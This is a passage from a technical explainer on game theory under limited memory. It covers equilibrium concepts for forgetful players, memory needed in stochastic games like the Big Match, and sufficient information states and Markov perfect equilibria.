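The existence result also covers stricter versions of the solution. In the larger game where the driver can surrender before the chase, one Nash equilibrium depends on the policeman's threat to cause an accident. Lambert and colleagues rule out this equilibrium with a multiselves version of perfect equilibrium, which requires strategies to be limits of equilibria in which players make small mistakes. Under this version, the driver flees, the policeman doesn't carry out the threat, and they play the chase as described above.

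Even under perfect recall, a CDT equilibrium in the basic sense need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a lone player can stop and get 1, or go on to a second decision where she chooses between 2 and 0. Her strategy is to stop, and to choose 0 if she ever reaches the second decision. Stopping is optimal given that she would choose 0 later, and she never reaches the second decision. The strategy is therefore a CDT equilibrium, even though she could get 2 by changing both choices.

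Lambert and colleagues close this gap with a refinement they call "multiselves Nash equilibrium". Each player's strategy, or another that leads to the same play, must also be a limit of strategies that use every action with positive probability. Along this sequence, with her opponents' strategies held fixed, the most she could gain from a change at a single visit must shrink to zero. In the example, small mistakes sometimes take her to the second decision, so she must choose 2 there, which means stopping is no longer best. Under perfect recall, the refinement matches Nash equilibrium exactly. Lambert and colleagues concede that the definition is "somewhat contrived", since it combines a test of single actions with an idea about whole plans.

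For their results, Lambert and colleagues assume that players base their beliefs on how often they make each visit, and that they control only their immediate action. They don't know whether solutions always exist if players form their beliefs differently, and they accept that the approach is less suitable when a player can control her later actions. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass instead have players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them.

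### How far a weak equilibrium can be from the best plan

In the CDT equilibrium of the chase, the driver does as badly as she can against the policeman's strategy. She escapes with probability 0.382, whereas against the same strategy she would escape with probability 0.553 if she always exited and 0.447 if she always continued. The CDT condition requires only that the slope of her payoff curve be zero, and because the curve bends upwards, that point is its minimum. For the lone driver, the same condition holds at the maximum.

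The loss can also be large without absentmindedness. If "right twice" pays 100 instead of 2 in the game with two picks, "left twice" is still an equilibrium and still pays 1. Tewolde and colleagues point out that replacing 100 with a larger number makes the ratio between these payoffs as large as we like. Even the requirement about small mistakes doesn't remove this equilibrium, because if one agent picks left except for rare slips, the other still does better by picking left.

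In the penalty shoot-out, the two coin tosses that guarantee the shooter one goal in four are part of a CDT equilibrium in which the keeper dives each way half the time. In another CDT equilibrium, she always shoots left, the keeper always dives left, and she never scores. She would have to change both of her choices to score, but each agent can change only one, and that would make her miss.

Judging play by weak equilibria can make memory look harmful to a lone player. Berker and colleagues call this a pathology, since she could always ignore what she remembers. For example, suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on to choose between 2 and 0, where "stop" and "choose 0" are the same action. If she can't tell the two decisions apart, she has one information state, so her only EDT equilibrium is her best strategy, which is to go on and choose 2. If she can tell them apart, that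 strategy is still an equilibrium, but so is stopping at once for 1.

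## Is the current state enough when play has no fixed end?

In the games so far, the rules made players forget things. But a player who remembers everything may still not need her memory. The stochastic games mentioned earlier, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, help show when. These games have finitely many states. At each stage, the current state and the two players' simultaneous actions determine how much Player 2 pays Player 1 and the probability of each possible next state. Both players see the current state and all past moves, so a player with a state-based strategy ignores only the stage number and the past moves.

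### With discounting or a known last stage

Suppose the payoff at stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹, where λ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives Shapley's proof that, as mentioned earlier, state-based strategies are then optimal. Let v(k) be the value of the game from state k, meaning the payoff that Player 1 can guarantee and that Player 2 can hold her to. It equals the value of a one-stage game in which each pair of actions pays

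λ × (payoff at this stage) + (1 − λ) × (expected value of the next state).

The factor 1 − λ shrinks any error in a guess at the values, so these equations have exactly one solution. The equations do not include the stage number, so Player 1 can use the same optimal lottery every time she is in state k.

For example, suppose each player either waits or acts. If both wait, Player 1 gets 0 and they play again. If exactly one acts, she gets 1 at that stage and at every later one. If both act, she gets 0 forever. Solving the equation shows that she should wait with probability 1/(1 + √λ), which is also the value of the game. With a discount rate of 1%, she waits with probability 10/11 at every stage.

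If the game has a known last stage instead, she should wait with probability 21/34 when three stages are left, 4/7 when two are left, and 1/2 when one is left. In the two-stage game, this guarantees her an average of 4/7, or about 0.571. If she had to use the same probabilities at both stages, she could guarantee only about 0.562.

With discounting, equilibria in state-based strategies also exist when there are more than two players or their interests are not opposed. Munk and Solan (2020), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, credit Fink and Takahashi with proving in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game has such an equilibrium. No player can gain by switching to a strategy that uses memory, because a player whose opponent follows a state-based strategy always has a deterministic state-based best reply, as Thuijsman notes in *A Survey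 on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*.

### Payoffs in the long run

Without discounting or a known last stage, we can judge a strategy by its average payoff in long games. Player 1 guarantees v in the long run if, for any margin, however small, she has a strategy whose average payoff is at least v minus that margin in every long enough game, whatever Player 2 does. She doesn't know how long the game will be, so she can't time her actions to its end.

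A lone player who sees the state still needs no memory. Renault states Blackwell's 1962 theorem that one deterministic state-based strategy is optimal for every sufficiently small discount rate. In the two-player waiting game above, Player 1 can act with a small probability δ at every stage. Someone is then sure to act eventually, and the chance that both act at once is at most δ, so she guarantees at least 1 − δ in the long run. She can therefore guarantee any payoff below 1, but not 1 itself. If she never acts, Player 2 can wait forever and she gets nothing.

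Everett proved in 1957 that such near-optimal state-based strategies exist whenever players receive payoffs only after the game has settled permanently into one state. Thuijsman lists other classes of games in which state-based strategies are fully optimal in the long run. These classes include games where only one player has a real choice in each state, and games where the same player's actions always determine how the state changes.

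### The Big Match

Gillette's Big Match, also from 1957, belongs to none of these classes. At each stage Player 2 picks 0 or 1, and Player 1 tries to predict his choice, earning 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The first time she predicts 1, the game effectively ends, and she receives that stage's payoff at every later stage.

Player 2 can hold Player 1 to an average of ½ by tossing a fair coin at every stage. If m stages are left and both players know it, Player 1 can guarantee ½ by stopping with probability 1/(m + 1). With a discount rate of λ, she can guarantee ½ by stopping with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage. Both probabilities fall towards zero as the game gets longer or the players become more patient. But if she never stops, Player 2 can hold her payoff to zero by picking 1 every time.

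No other state-based strategy does better in the long run. If Player 1 stops with the same positive probability p at every stage, Player 2 can always pick 0. Player 1 then earns a point at each stage until she stops, which takes 1/p stages on average, and gets 0 forever after. Over a long game the early points hardly affect her average, so she guarantees only 0.

Letting her strategy also depend on the stage number doesn't help. Let pₜ be the probability that she stops at stage t if she has not stopped before. There are two cases.

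- **The probabilities pₜ add up to infinity.** She is then certain to stop eventually. Player 2 always picks 0, so she stops on a wrong prediction and gets 0 forever.
- **They have a finite sum.** Player 2 chooses a stage N late enough that the probabilities from N onwards add up to less than ε. He picks 0 before stage N and 1 from then on. If she stops before N, she gets 0 forever. If she never stops, she earns nothing after N. She can do well only by stopping at N or later, which has a probability of less than ε.

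For example, suppose pₜ = 1/(t + 1)². From stage 100 onwards, these probabilities add up to less than 0.01. Player 2 can keep Player 1's long-run average below 0.01 by picking 0 for 99 stages and 1 forever after. He needs to know her strategy, but he doesn't have to react to her moves.

The switch is essential. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, consider what happens if Player 2 must use a state-based strategy. Player 1 can then toss a fair coin before the first stage, stop at once on heads and never stop on tails. If Player 2 picks 1 with probability y, Player 1 averages y on heads and 1 − y on tails, or ½ overall.

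Even against such an opponent, a clock is not always enough. Grand-Clément and Vieille give Player 2 a third action, which pays Player 1 ½ for that stage and lets the game continue even if she tried to stop it. Player 1 now does best to toss a coin before each stage, trying to stop until the first tails and predicting 0 forever after that. This guarantees her ½ in the long run, but she has to remember whether the coin has landed tails. A time-indexed strategy can't reproduce this pattern. Under such a strategy, she decides independently at each stage whether to try to stop, so the variance of the number of attempts can't exceed its mean. With the coin, the number of attempts has mean 1 and variance 2.

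### Keeping score

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that Player 1 can get as close to ½ as she likes in the original Big Match if she uses her record. Renault presents a version of their strategy in which she keeps track of her lead m, the number of right predictions so far minus the number of wrong ones. She chooses a whole number M in advance and stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

Player 1 rarely risks stopping when she has been doing well. She is more likely to stop when Player 2 has often picked 1, because her lead is then low, and she is certain to stop if it falls to −M.

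This strategy defeats the earlier attack. If Player 2 picks 0 for 99 stages, her lead rises to 99 and her chance of stopping becomes very small. If he then picks 1 at every stage, her lead falls by one per stage. She is certain to stop by the time it reaches −M, and she will be right because he is picking 1.

Renault proves that her average over T stages is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

With M = 9 this is 0.45 − 4.5/T, and with M = 99 it is 0.495 − 49.5/T. In the proof, we give her an imaginary payoff of ½ at each stage before she stops. This is close to her real payoff, because her lead never falls below −M and so she is right nearly half the time or more. We then check that neither of Player 2's choices can push her expected imaginary payoff below w(M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

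When M = 9, she stops at the first stage with probability 1/100. If Player 2 picks 1, stopping wins her 1 forever. Otherwise her lead drops by one, as if she had started with M = 8, so her expected payoff is at least 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × w(8) = 0.45. If he picks 0, stopping gives her nothing. Otherwise her lead rises by one, so her expected payoff is at least 0.99 × w(10) = 0.45. The two bounds are equal for every M, so they are equal at every stage.

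Mertens and Neyman extended this result in 1981 to every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. In their strategy, Player 1 plays as if the game were discounted but changes the discount rate as she goes. After good payoffs she lowers it and plays more patiently, and after bad ones she raises it. In the Big Match, a higher rate means a higher chance of stopping.

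### How much of the record is needed?

The lead in the Big Match can take more and more values as the game goes on, so Player 1 needs more and more memory. Hansen and colleagues studied how far she can reduce this memory and found that it depends on whether Player 2 can see it. They call memory private if she can hide it, which requires updating it at random. If she updates it by a fixed rule, it is public, because Player 2 can work out its contents from the moves he sees.

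In earlier work they proved that a clock and one bit of private memory are enough to get arbitrarily close to ½. A clock alone guarantees nothing. According to Grand-Clément and Vieille, no strategy with finite memory and no clock comes close to ½ either. A clock and two bits of private memory are enough for every game in which the state can change at most once.

Finite public memory is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. Hansen and colleagues prove this by extending the argument against time-indexed strategies. Suppose Player 1 has M memory states and Player 2 starts by always picking 0. If she still earns a noticeable amount at some late stages, some memory state must be fairly likely at each of them. She must also rarely stop in those states, or she would already have stopped on a wrong prediction. Player 2 can therefore plan instead to pick 1 at these late combinations of stage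 and memory state. If he starts late enough, she has very little chance of stopping while he picks 1.

He repeats this to build a long list of plans. Each stage has only M memory states, so he can make only a limited number of changes there. So at any sufficiently late stage, at most M + 1 plans on the list let her earn much. He makes the list much longer than M + 1 and picks one plan from it at random, which keeps her average payoff near zero.

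Public memory is enough for near-optimal play if it can grow slowly. Hansen and colleagues show that in every stochastic game of this kind, about log n public memory states are enough for the first n stages. Player 1 replaces the exact running score in Mertens and Neyman's strategy with a coarse score, whose levels are each a fixed factor higher than the one below. She moves up or down a level only occasionally, with a probability that makes the average change equal to the change in the exact score. To come within 0.1 of the value, she uses levels about 1.1% apart. A score that grows a million-fold then needs about 1,250 levels, and one that grows a trillion-fold needs about 2,500. If the updating rule is fixed and ignores the clock, the number of memory states in the Big Match has to grow in proportion to n.

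| What Player 1 uses in the Big Match | What she can guarantee in the long run |
|---|---|
| Current state | 0 |
| Current state and a clock | 0 |
| A clock and any finite public memory | 0 |
| A clock and one private bit | Arbitrarily close to ½ |
| About log n public memory states | Arbitrarily close to ½ |
| The whole record | Arbitrarily close to ½ |

Hansen and colleagues leave open whether log n is the smallest possible number of public states, and whether finite private memory is enough in every stochastic game. Private memory is also risky to back up, because an opponent who reads any copy can exploit the strategy. A player who relies on public memory can safely keep as many copies as she likes.

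### Equilibria that need memory

When players' interests are not strictly opposed, they may need memory to deter each other from deviating. In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, Hansen and Raskin (2019) describe a game in which two players take turns to continue or try to quit. Each attempt to quit succeeds with probability 3/4. Both players win with probability 2/3 if Player 1 quits successfully, but only 1/3 if Player 2 does. Each time Player 2 continues, he has a 1/4 chance of losing for good, although play goes on. If nobody ever quits successfully, Player 1 wins and Player 2 loses.

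There is no equilibrium in state-based strategies. If Player 2 never quits, Player 1 wins by waiting, so she won't quit either, and he would then rather quit. If he sometimes quits, she should try to quit at every turn, because her attempts give better odds. But if she does that, he does better not to quit himself.

One bit of shared memory solves the problem. Player 2 continues until he has lost and then tries to quit at every turn. He has nothing left to lose, and this prevents Player 1 from winning simply by waiting. She therefore tries to quit at every turn from the beginning. Without memory, the players could still come very close to an equilibrium. If she always tries to quit and he does so with a tiny probability, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

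With three players, even an approximate equilibrium may require strategies that depend on the stage number. In *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997), Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze study a game in which three players simultaneously choose at each stage whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the players receive the payoffs below. If nobody ever quits, all three get 0.

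| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the players sit in a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, a player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3, and the previous one gets 0. Each player therefore hopes that the player before her will quit.

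A state-based strategy is just a fixed probability of quitting at each stage. We can rule out an equilibrium in such strategies by asking how many players ever quit:

- **Nobody quits.** Everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.
- **Only Player 1 quits.** Player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting at once, whether or not Player 1 quits at the same stage.
- **Players 1 and 2 quit.** Player 2 could get 3 by waiting for Player 1, but gets at most 1 by quitting.
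- **All three quit.** Going round the circle, at least one player has a predecessor who quits at least as often as her successor does. Suppose it is Player 1. If she waits, Player 3 is at least as likely as Player 2 to be the one who quits alone. The first outcome pays her 3 and the second pays 0, and she gets 1 if they quit together, so she expects at least 1. If she quits, she gets 1 unless Player 3 quits too, in which case she gets 0. She therefore expects less than 1 and should never quit.

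The other cases with one or two quitters are the same by symmetry.

The players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability ½ at the first stage while the others continue. Player 2 does the same at the second stage and Player 3 at the third, and then the cycle starts again. The expected payoffs at the start are 1, 2 and 1.

To check this, suppose it is Player 1's turn. If she quits, she gets 1. If she continues, she becomes the player whose turn has just passed, which also gives her 1. Player 2 expects 2 from the plan. If he quits now, he gets 1 when Player 1 continues and 0 when she quits, for an average of ½. Player 3 expects 1 from the plan and would also get 1 by quitting. Nobody gains by deviating at this turn or any later one.

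Until the game ends, the players' records show only that everyone has continued at every stage. The players can therefore learn only how many stages have passed, and the only memory they need is a counter that cycles through three values. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze prove that every equilibrium of this game is cyclic and that the game has no state-based equilibrium, even an approximate one.

With discounting, the game does have a state-based equilibrium, as Fink's theorem guarantees. If the discount rate is 1%, for example, each player quits with probability just under 1% at every stage. Discounting makes later payoffs worth less, which offsets the advantage of waiting for someone else to quit. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the probability of quitting, and in the limit nobody quits and everyone gets 0.

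Taking turns works more generally with three players. According to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017), Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player game of this type has an approximate equilibrium that is either state-based or has at most one player quitting with positive probability at each stage. Solan and Vieille later found a four-player game that has an approximate equilibrium but none of either kind. As of December 2025, it was still unknown whether every stochastic game with more than two players has an approximate long-run equilibrium, even when strategies can use any amount of memory. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) settled a further class of cases that month.

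### When a player can't see the state

In all these games the players know which state they are in. If a player receives only an imperfect observation of the state, she can use her record to work out which states are possible and base her actions on that set. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, show that this can fail if she doesn't randomise. They study games in which Player 1 tries to reach a target and Player 2 tries to stop her. Player 1 wins if she reaches it with probability 1, or in an easier version of the problem, with any positive probability. (No algorithm can decide in general whether she can reach it with probability at least ½.)

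In one example, Player 2 secretly chooses one of two starting states, like hiding a prize behind one of two doors, and Player 1 sees nothing until she reaches the target. At each stage she tries a door. The right one opens half the time, and the wrong one never does. A failed attempt does not rule out either door, so the set of possible states stays the same. If her action depends only on this set and she doesn't randomise, she tries the same door forever, and Player 2 can put the prize behind the other one. If she alternates between the doors, she eventually finds the prize with probability 1.

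A clock would be enough to make her alternate. Chatterjee and Doyen give a more general solution, in which she tracks both the set of possible states and a second set of those for which she still has to try to reach the target. At first the second set contains both doors. Trying the first door removes it, leaving only the second. Trying the second door empties the set, and she starts again with both. In games where Player 2 sees everything, a player who can win without randomising can always do so by basing her actions on these two sets. With n states there are at most 3ⁿ pairs of sets, since each state is either impossible, possible but not in the second set, or in both sets.

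Randomising removes the need for memory in the door game, because tossing a coin at every stage also finds the prize with probability 1. More generally, if Player 1 has a randomised strategy that reaches the target with positive probability, she can also do so by choosing among all her actions with equal probability at every stage. To reach it with probability 1, she may need to keep track of the set of possible states. That set is enough if she can see which action each random draw produces. If she can't, the set may not be enough, and Chatterjee and Doyen point out that this contradicts an earlier published result.

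Deterministic strategies can need far more memory when Player 2 is the one who can't see the state. Player 1 then sees everything, which lets her win from more states than she could with less information. If she can win at all, she can do so with a randomised state-based strategy, but if she may not randomise, the memory she needs can grow as a tower of exponentials in the size of the game. Chatterjee and Doyen describe this as surprising, because she has more information than in the door game and her opponent has less.

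## When does a summary of the past lose nothing?

In the door game, a failed attempt never rules a door out, so a player who tracks only which doors could hide the prize may try the same door forever. But each failure makes it less likely that the prize is behind the door she tried. If she tracks these probabilities instead, she can search as well as someone who remembers every attempt.

### A summary for one player

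Suppose chance hides the prize, with probability ½ behind each door. The player earns 1 when she finds it, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per stage. As before, the right door opens on half of her attempts and the wrong one never opens. Let d be the number of failed attempts at the first door minus the number at the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is behind the first door is

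p = 1/(1 + 2ᵈ).

The probability assigned to the first door falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failure there and to 1/5 after two. A failure at the second door then brings it back to 1/3. The order of the attempts does not affect this probability.

If she tries the first door next, she finds the prize with probability p/2, and otherwise d rises by one. If she tries the second, she finds it with probability (1 − p)/2, and otherwise d falls by one. Her full record would give her the same probabilities.

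Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define this property in general. Suppose a player keeps a summary z of her record h, and updates it after each stage from its old value, her action and her new observation. The summary is a sufficient information state if, for every record and every action a, two conditions hold:

- The expected reward depends only on the summary and the action: E[reward | h, a] = r(z, a).
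- So do the probabilities of the next summary: P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

A player with such a summary loses nothing by forgetting the rest of her record. If the game has a last stage, we can show this by working backwards. At the last stage, the best action depends only on z, because the expected reward does. One stage earlier, each action gives an expected reward that depends only on z, and leads to summaries whose values we already know, with probabilities that depend only on z. So the best action again depends only on z, and the same argument works at every earlier stage. If play never ends and payoffs shrink by a factor γ per stage, the value of each summary satisfies

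V(z) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(z, a) + γ × Σ P(z′ | z, a)V(z′),

and choosing a maximising action at every summary is optimal. The resulting strategy is state-based, with the summary as the state.

In the door game, the best rule is to try the more likely door, which earns about 0.80 on average. Tossing a coin before each attempt earns 0.77, and always trying the same door earns 0.45.

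The two conditions are sufficient for optimal play but not necessary. The player could also earn 0.80 by remembering only her last attempt and switching doors every time. But her last attempt is not a sufficient information state, because after a failure at the first door p might be 1/3 or 1/5, depending on what came before. The conditions have to hold for every record, including records that never occur if she switches every time.

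### States, beliefs and estimates

In a Markov decision process, a single player sees the current state, which together with her action determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The current state therefore meets both conditions by definition.

In a partially observed process she doesn't see the state, but she can compute a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given her record. If her belief in state s is b(s), and she takes action a and observes y, her new belief in state s′ is proportional to

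Σ b(s) × P(s′, y | s, a), summed over all states s.

The player needs only her old belief, her action and the new observation to compute her new belief. Her belief also determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation, so it is a sufficient information state. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives a second definition of an information state, as a summary that a player can update step by step and use to predict the next reward and observation.

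Some games have a simpler summary. In the example with two identical rooms, the player always ends up in the first room after action A and in the second after B, wherever she started. So after the first stage, she can infer which room she is in from her last action and needs to remember nothing else.

Remembering a fixed number of recent observations is not always enough, and Sinha and Mahajan give this kind of summary as a simple counterexample. If a player sees a symbol and has to name it ten stages later, a record of the last five stages will not contain it.

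A player could also reduce her belief to a single best estimate of the state and act as if it were correct. She loses nothing by doing this in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where the state changes linearly, the objective is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. For other smooth problems, *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in terms of the expected estimation error.

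But the loss can be large when a player can buy information. Suppose she earns 1 for guessing a coin toss correctly and can pay 0.1 to look first. If she treats her estimate as certain, she never pays to look and earns 0.5 on average, whereas if she uses her belief, she looks and earns 0.9.

Bozkurt and colleagues also note that a lone player's belief does not depend on her strategy. Her record already contains her actions, so her reasons for taking them don't affect what she should infer about the state. An opponent's reasons do matter to her inference, because his actions may reveal what he knows.

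### Summaries that work together

*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) extends sufficient information states to games with several players. The games have a fixed number of stages, and every player has perfect recall. Each player also keeps a summary of her record, and her strategy gives a lottery for each summary at each stage. In the earlier games with forgetful players, a player could deviate only to strategies that her limited memory allowed. Here she can deviate to strategies that use her whole record, so in equilibrium she cannot gain by using more of her record than the summary.

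Whether a summary is sufficient depends on what the other players do. Suppose two players repeat the same game. A player can ignore the past if her opponent ignores it too. But if he copies her previous move, she has to remember that move to predict his next one.

Tang and colleagues call a set of summaries, one per player, *mutually sufficient* if each player's summary is a sufficient information state whenever the others use strategies based on their own summaries. It is enough that each player would always assign the same probabilities to the current state and the other players' summaries whether she used her summary or her record. In a repeated game where everyone sees every move, even empty summaries are mutually sufficient, because no player needs to remember the past if nobody else reacts to it.

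With mutually sufficient summaries, there is always an equilibrium in which every player uses only her summary. Tang and colleagues prove this with the fixed-point theorem that Nash used. They hold the other players' summary-based strategies fixed, so each player has a one-person problem that she can solve backwards. She can choose the best lottery for each summary separately, and any combination of these choices is a best reply. An average of two best replies is therefore also a best reply, as the theorem requires. This fails for the forgetful shooter, whose two choices have to match.

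The proof must handle summaries that never arise in play, since conditional probabilities can jump when the chance of reaching a summary falls to zero. Tang and colleagues therefore first require players to use every action with probability at least ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. They cannot start from a mixed-strategy equilibrium and convert it with Kuhn's theorem, because a player's current summary may not reveal her earlier summaries.

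The same construction produces a sequential equilibrium. In this stricter solution, each player's choices must be optimal at every point where she might have to act, even if play never gets there. Her expectations at such points must be limits of those she would have if all players occasionally made mistakes.

These results do not cover long-run averages in games without a known end, such as the Big Match.

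### A threat that depends on memory

Mutual sufficiency guarantees one equilibrium, but it may not preserve the others. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a game between Alice and Bob. Alice chooses 0 or 1, and Bob pays her that amount. Bob sees her choice and then picks −1 or +1, which is added to Alice's payoff without affecting his own.

Suppose Bob's summary is empty and Alice keeps her whole record. These summaries are mutually sufficient, since nothing in Bob's record affects what he can earn at the second stage. In one equilibrium, Alice chooses 1 and Bob picks +1 whatever she does. Alice gets 2 and Bob gets −1.

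In another equilibrium, Bob picks +1 if Alice chose 0 and −1 if she chose 1. Alice would get 1 + (−1) = 0 by taking the money, so she chooses 0 and gets 1, while Bob gets 0. This equilibrium depends on Bob's threat to pick −1, which he can make only if he remembers her choice. With an empty summary, he has to act the same way in both cases, so Alice always takes the money and Bob gets −1.

The threat is credible because Bob loses nothing by punishing Alice, so requiring a sequential equilibrium doesn't rule it out. Bob doesn't have to punish her every time. If he picks +1 with probability x after she chooses 0 and probability y after she chooses 1, Alice expects 2x − 1 from choosing 0 and 2y from choosing 1. She is willing to leave the money if x is at least y + ½.

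In a two-player zero-sum game with mutually sufficient summaries, restricting players to strategies that use only the summaries eliminates no equilibrium payoffs. All equilibria of the game give the same payoffs, and at least one of them uses only the summaries.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

Economists often study games in which everyone sees the current state and all past actions, but assume that players respond only to the state. Tang and colleagues show that the state is then mutually sufficient, so a finite game has an equilibrium in which players respond only to the state. Such equilibria may not reproduce the payoffs of other equilibria. If the players' strategies are also optimal after every history, economists call the equilibrium Markov perfect.

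Modellers used to decide case by case what to include in the state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, derive the state from the payoffs. They sort the histories at each stage into groups. A grouping is consistent if, whenever each of the other players acts the same way after every history in a group, a player's preferences over her plans are also the same after every history in that group. The coarsest consistent grouping defines the state, and a Markov strategy depends only on this state and the stage.

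This grouping is based on preferences rather than total payoffs, so money that a player has already received does not matter. Maskin and Tirole describe this principle as "bygones are bygones". In the game above, Bob is indifferent after either of Alice's choices, so the two histories belong in the same group. Alice therefore takes the money in every Markov perfect equilibrium.

There cannot be two different coarsest groupings. Suppose two groupings are both consistent, and merge any groups that overlap. Any two histories in a merged group are connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a group in one of the original groupings. If the other players act alike throughout the merged group, the player's preferences stay the same at each step of the chain, and so for the whole group. The merged grouping is therefore consistent too. (In some games, players who move at the same time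 can have different groupings, but the coarsest set of groupings is still unique.)

Maskin and Tirole also define a stationary version, in which histories at different stages can belong to the same group. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, proves uniqueness for this version and games with infinitely many actions.

The three-player quitting game shows the difference between Markov and stationary strategies. At each stage there is only one history after which the game is still going, so players who take turns to quit are using Markov strategies. But the game looks the same at every stage, so a player using a stationary strategy must quit with the same probability each time. As we saw, no stationary equilibrium exists without discounting.

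A small change in payoffs can change what counts as the state. Suppose Bob receives an extra 0.01 for picking +1 after Alice chooses 0, or for picking −1 after she chooses 1. He now has to remember her choice to maximise his own payoff, and his best reply is what he earlier threatened to do, so Alice leaves the money. Maskin and Tirole prove that, for almost all payoffs, a game still has an equilibrium close to the original Markov perfect one after a small change. The game without the extra 0.01 is an exception because Bob is exactly indifferent.

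### Keeping every equilibrium payoff

To preserve threats, a player's summary has to contain everything in her record that reveals how the others have played. Tang and colleagues call a summary k *unilaterally sufficient* if

P(state, all records | k) = F(her own record | k) × Φ(state, the others' records | k),

where F depends only on her own strategy and Φ only on the others' strategies. This has two consequences. Once she knows k, the rest of her record doesn't help her predict the state or what the others have seen. It also contains no evidence about which strategies they are using.

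Bob's empty summary fails this test because the probability that he has seen a 1 depends on Alice's strategy. If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, the summaries are also mutually sufficient, but the converse is false.

Suppose a dealer gives Alice a private card, red or black with equal probability. She bids on every red card and on half of the black ones. The dealer then replaces her card with a fresh one, and the old card has no further effect on anyone's payoff. Everyone sees her bids, but nobody else ever sees her cards. Alice loses nothing by forgetting the old card, as long as she remembers the public bids and her new card.

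Suppose her original strategy is to bid in the second round exactly when her first card was red. If she bid in the first round, the card was red with probability ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3. If she didn't bid, it was certainly black. She can therefore switch to bidding in the second round with probability 2/3 if she bid in the first, and never otherwise. The two strategies look the same to the other players, because the old card served only as a private source of randomness, and she can use a die for that instead.

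Tang and colleagues apply this replacement in general. If the player's original strategy takes action a with probability g(a | h) after record h, the new one takes it with probability

ρ(a | k) = Σ g(a | h) × F(h | k), summed over all records h.

This gives every player the same expected payoff as before, whatever strategies the other players use. If the original strategies formed an equilibrium, the player's new strategy is still a best reply. The others can't gain by deviating, because any deviation earns them what it would have earned against her old strategy. Replacing each player's strategy in turn gives an equilibrium with the original payoffs in which every strategy depends only on summaries.

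So unilaterally sufficient summaries preserve the payoffs of every Bayes–Nash equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in a game with private information). Tang and colleagues prove the same for sequential equilibria by applying the replacement to each strategy in a sequence of strategies that use every action.

They also find a broad class of games where players can forget part of their records. Each player has a private state that changes with everyone's actions and with random noise that is independent across players. Players see all actions and imperfect signals of one another's states. A player can forget her earlier private states, but she must keep her current one and the whole public record.

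### Payoffs that depend on strange beliefs

Unilaterally sufficient summaries can lose payoffs under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a weaker solution concept. This equilibrium requires players to act optimally given their beliefs, but lets them believe anything at points that play never reaches. Tang and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each have a private type, independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. Only Bob's type affects payoffs.

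Bob first picks −1 or +1. If he picks −1, he earns 0.2 and Alice loses 1. Alice and Bob then simultaneously choose −1, 0 or +1. Alice earns 1 if she names Bob's type or plays 0, and Bob loses 1 if his choice matches hers.

In one equilibrium, Bob picks +1 at the first stage and Alice then plays 0, so Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0. If he picks −1 instead, she names her own type with probability 2/3 and plays 0 with probability 1/3. Bob doesn't know her type, so to him all three of her actions are equally likely. He would match her one time in three, for an expected payoff of 0.2 − 1/3. This is less than 0, so he prefers +1.

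This is optimal for Alice only if she is certain, after Bob picks −1, that his type is the same as hers. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief even though her type contains no information about his.

Alice's own type doesn't affect anyone's payoff, and a summary that leaves it out is unilaterally sufficient. But with that summary, she must have a single belief about Bob's type after he picks −1. No single belief makes all three actions optimal, because naming −1 is optimal only if she is certain his type is −1, and naming +1 only if she is certain it is +1. At least one action is therefore never optimal, and Bob can safely choose it at the second stage. So he picks −1 at the first stage and keeps the 0.2, while Alice's total falls from 1 to 0.

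The lost payoffs can still be achieved in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium where Alice plays each action with probability 1/3 if Bob picks −1, because Bayes–Nash equilibrium doesn't require her unused threat to be optimal. No sequential equilibrium gave the original payoffs, because sequential equilibrium requires Alice to have the same belief about Bob whatever her own type.

### When two situations call for the same belief but different play

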